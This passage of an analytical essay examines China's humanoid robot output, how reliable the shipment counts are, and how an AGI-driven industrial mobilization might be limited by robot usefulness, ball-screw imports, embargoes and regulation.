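Production has grown quickly too, though the counts disagree. China shipped about 17,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Xinhua. An industry report described by Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, says it shipped over 40,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, or 97% of the world total. But the Chinese company AgiBot shipped 9,700 in those months, which Counterpoint Research counted as 43.1% of world shipments, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies

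9,700 / 0.431 = about 22,500 humanoids worldwide

The two sources may define a humanoid differently, or 40,000 may be a running total, since 17,000 and 22,500 add up to almost that number. To reach the 2026 forecast of 100,000, companies would have to make about 60,000 in the second half of the year if the higher count is right, and nearly 80,000 if the lower one is.

Even on the lower count, manufacturers ship far more humanoids than factories put to work. AgiBot planned to have 100 of its G2 robots deployed in the third quarter, about 1% of what it had shipped in the first half. Many of the others entertain people. A livestreamer in Hangzhou who rents them out for 3,000 yuan ($443) a day calls them "basically oversized toys" in *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026).

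The robots that work in factories do narrow jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes one that separates pieces of fabric. Its maker, Aitu, says it succeeds 97% of the time with a single fabric and product, and could pay for itself in about 18 months. Another robot cut the time to make a hole in a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9 seconds. These results are useful, but they come from companies that want to sell robots. Aitu's general manager says that humanoids still can't run a whole production process without people. Executives quoted in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) say the machines struggle when a task differs from their programmed routine.

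Robot makers could already supply more robots than customers want. Matrix Robotics in Shanghai had made a few hundred robots and had about 1,000 orders, but said it could deliver 5,000 in 2026 (Chan, *China can build humanoids at scale*, 2026). Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, regards reliability and cost as the industry's next test, now that companies have begun to produce in volume. Investors may also be getting less patient. Regulators have reportedly become stricter about which humanoid companies can go public, and prefer those with repeat customers or shrinking losses (Gasgoo, *Robot "IPO Wave" Hits the Brakes*, 2026).

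So far, China's robot drive has followed the early growth of its solar and battery industries. Many companies entered, output rose quickly, and capacity exceeded demand. The drive hasn't yet shown that six months of pressure can make robots useful.

AGI could change that. If better AI let existing robots do general work, companies with spare capacity could raise output almost at once, and robots already in showrooms could move to factories after a software update. But present gear supplies would limit the increase to fivefold, from 100,000 humanoids a year to 500,000, and makers would then have to wait for more gears. Robots built for dancing might also wear out quickly under factory loads, so some of those already sold would be of little use.

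### Lost customers, sanctions and blockade

China could trade with almost every country during most of its buildouts, but a mobilization after AGI might begin during a war or an embargo. Restricted trade could slow growth, since the zones in *AI 2027* double in size in less than a year partly because they can trade with the existing economy.

Losing export customers might even help mobilization at first. Foreign customers buy most of the ships China builds and many of its solar panels and batteries. If they stopped buying, shipyards and factories would have room for government orders. The workers would still need wages, but the government could pay those in yuan.

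Losing imports would do more damage, because a factory can only make as many robots as its scarcest part allows. At last count, China imported about 90% of its ball screws. If those imports stopped, a company that could get only one in ten of the screws it needed from Chinese makers would have to cut output by 90% once its stocks ran out.

China could respond to an embargo on ball screws by making its own. Under export controls, Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment have gained roughly eight percentage points of their home market a year. At that pace, replacing imported ball screws would take more than a decade. It should go faster, because ball screws are far simpler than most chipmaking tools and the government could divert screws from makers of less urgent machines. It could also stockpile them, since they are small and keep well. If China saw an embargo coming, it could probably get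 through the first year or two this way, but a surprise embargo would be much worse.

A naval blockade would also cut off much of the oil and iron ore that China buys abroad. It would probably limit the building of ships, power lines and factories before that of robots, which contain little steel by comparison. The fall in house building has freed some steelmaking capacity, but steelworks need ore or scrap to use it.

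AI would also need imported chips. In *AI 2027*, more than 80% of American AI chips come from Taiwan, so a war there would hurt both the United States and China. China would depend on the chips it already had and the limited number its own factories could make.

### Which slow steps could AI remove?

AI could most easily speed up planning and design, but those stages take little time when the robot already exists. Removing both from the ordinary column of the staged estimate cuts the total from 19–36 months to 18–30. To save much more time, AI would have to speed up the physical work.

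Ramp-up is the most promising place to start. Suppose engineers need 20 trials to tune a new production line, and each trial takes two weeks, for a total of 40 weeks. An AI that chose better trials might need only five, which would take ten weeks. It couldn't shorten a trial that has to wait for parts to age or wear, but it could run several at once if the company had enough machines.

AI could also get more out of human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over:

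2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run companies) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10

The first factor assumes that AI could bring average workers close to the level of the best by watching them through cameras and giving them constant advice. The second compares average companies with the best-run ones. The third assumes that office workers who lose their jobs to AI would take up manual work.

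That is probably too high for the first year of a Chinese mobilization. China's best battery and car companies already run their factories well, so they have less to gain than an average company. A redundant accountant wouldn't become a good welder in a month, even with an AI giving instructions. Ten times as much effort from gear makers wouldn't produce ten times as many gears if their machines already ran day and night. Still, doubling the output of existing factories would be a huge gain, and it would need no construction.

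None of this would work unless officials let the AI make decisions quickly. China is still writing standards for ordinary humanoid robots. In August 2026 the industry ministry proposed creating at least 100 of them by 2028, according to *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In an emergency, the government could skip some of these standards and AI could draft the rest in days, but testing them would take longer.

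Waiving red tape would probably save more time in the United States than in China, because it delays American builders more. American companies can also convert existing car plants. If AGI let both countries build in six months, China would lose much of its lead in construction time. It would still have a large network of parts makers close to its robot factories, which would be much harder to copy in American zones.
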